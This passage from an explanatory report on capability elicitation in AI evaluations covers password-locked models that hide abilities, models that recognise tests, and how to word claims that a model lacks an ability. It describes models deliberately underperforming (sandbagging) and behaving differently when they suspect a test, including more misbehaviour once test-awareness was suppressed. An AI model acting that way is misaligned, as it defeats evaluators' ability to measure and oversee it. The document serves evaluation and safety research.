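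In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared training with methods that need fewer resources. They used ordinary password-locked models and a new kind they designed to be harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the concealed ability in both kinds, but steering with an added vector, the method Karvonen used on his chess models, did not. On programming tasks, prompting also failed on the harder kind, and only further training restored the ability. Combining methods helped.

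A tester who had relied on prompts would therefore have been right about the multiple-choice questions and badly wrong about the programs, and could not have told this from the scores. The ability to write programs may have been harder to recover because a working program needs hundreds of suitable tokens in a row, while choosing a letter needs only a slight shift in a few probabilities.

In these experiments, researchers used fairly short training to make the models hide an ability, so similarly short training may be enough to undo it. An ability hidden for some other reason might be harder or easier to bring out. It can also be unclear whether the training revealed the ability or taught it. With these models, testers can use the password to see what the model could do beforehand. With an ordinary model, they can give the same training to a weaker model that is known to lack the ability.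 If a few dozen examples make the weaker model just as good, the examples probably taught the ability rather than revealed it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because the prompt looks like a test. Tests tend to have tidy questions, invented company names and an obvious opportunity to do something forbidden, and a model that has read many descriptions of tests can recognize these signs. It may then become more cautious or refuse, which makes it look less able or better behaved than it would be in use. Some models may also deliberately do worse than they could, and a low score alone is not enough to tell this from inability.

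Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and asked models to say which were which. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the people in the study reached 92%.

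In ordinary testing, the model isn't asked outright whether it is being tested, as it was in that experiment, and it may not mention its suspicion. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published with the model in 2025, states that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the conversations in one automated set of behaviour tests. The model could have recognised tests more often than that, since a model can react to the signs of a test without writing about them.

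Anthropic also tested whether recognising a test affected the model's behaviour. Its researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with the idea of being tested and repeated some of the tests. Misbehaviour increased somewhat in some of them. This is better evidence than counting remarks, because it changes the suspected cause and keeps the prompt the same. But suppressing these patterns can also disturb other things in the model, so part of the increase may have nothing to do with recognising a test.

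Refusals are a more common problem for claims of inability than the model recognizing that it is being tested. A tester can deal with refusals by using a version of the model that the developer has not trained to refuse. Recognition is harder to remove, and testers usually address it by building the test from real material, such as files and conversations, so that it differs less from ordinary use.

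### What rules and guidance ask for

Evaluators increasingly have to show that they tried to elicit a capability before they report that a model lacks it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for signatories to test their most capable models with elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, and to minimize the risk of underestimating them. The methods it lists include more computation at test time, better harnesses and tools, prompt design and further training.

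The Code also sets two reference points for how much effort is enough. Testers should match what realistic attackers could do to get the ability out of the model, and the conditions in which people will use the model, including the tools they will have. Both are more useful than a demand for "maximum" effort, which no tester could prove they had met. They still leave a good deal to judgement, because for some risks a lone amateur and a state agency are both realistic attackers, and their budgets differ enormously.

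In its *Guidelines for capability elicitation* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, asks testers to read the failed runs and separate real failures from spurious ones. A failure is spurious if the model refused, misused a tool because of a confusing format, or gave up early, since a little more work on the prompt, the tools or the training would probably fix it. If most failures are spurious, the score measures how far the tester has got with the configuration. Sorting the failures on Apple's puzzles this way would have removed the impossible river crossings and the lists that models cut short, and left the wrong moves at eight disks.

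*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, treats the search for a good configuration as an experiment in its own right. Tuning on the test questions inflates a score, as does choosing whichever of many prompts happened to score highest. But when a team claims that a model cannot do something, the greater risk is that the team tuned too little.

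### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The claim "the model cannot help with an attack" is therefore ambiguous, because it could be true of one product and false of the other.

| Claim | Configuration that can support it |
|---|---|
| People who use Fable 5.1 cannot get this help | Fable's safeguards on, with testers trying to get around them |
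| People who use Mythos 5.1 cannot get this help | Mythos's safeguards on, with the tools its users have |
| The weights do not hold the ability | Safeguards off, with further training and strong tools |

The third claim, that the weights lack the ability, is the hardest to establish. It is also the most useful, because it implies the other two and holds however the safeguards change. The first claim depends on the filter as well as the model, so it holds only while the filter is in place. A refusal from Fable is no evidence for the third claim.

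The distinction also matters if the weights are stolen. A thief who copied the weights would not get the safeguards, and could train the model further. Further training recovered concealed programming ability when prompts had failed. A risk assessment that covers theft therefore has to rely on tests without safeguards, even if no customer will ever use the model that way.

### The wording of a defensible claim

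A model that fails every attempt in a test may still succeed on a later one. If it fails n independent attempts, its true success rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the 95% confidence level. After 100 failures that is 3% per attempt, and someone who could make 50 attempts at that rate would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. A result of "0 out of 100" is reassuring only if the user gets few attempts or cannot recognise a success.

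The calculation accounts only for chance in the configuration that was tested. To allow for a better configuration, a tester needs a margin between the best result and the level that would be a concern. The EU Code asks for such a margin, partly because elicitation may be insufficient. Its size should depend on how much scores on similar tasks have risen when people improved the configuration. A margin of ten points might be enough for a question-and-answer test but would be far too small for long tasks with tools, given that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13% to 98% on the same public games.

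The claim should therefore state the model and its safeguards, the configurations tried, the effort spent, and the margin left. Here is an invented example for a test of computer attacks.

> We tested the September version of the model with all safeguards off. It completed none of the 12 simulated attacks in ten attempts at each. Three people spent six weeks on elicitation. They tried four harnesses, allowed up to five million tokens per attempt, and trained one version further on 300 similar solved exercises. In its best run, the model completed four of the nine steps in an attack. We read all 120 failed runs and judged that faults in our tools caused 8 of the failures. We would be concerned if the model completed seven steps. These results do not cover larger budgets or help from an expert, and we will repeat the tests if either becomes likely.
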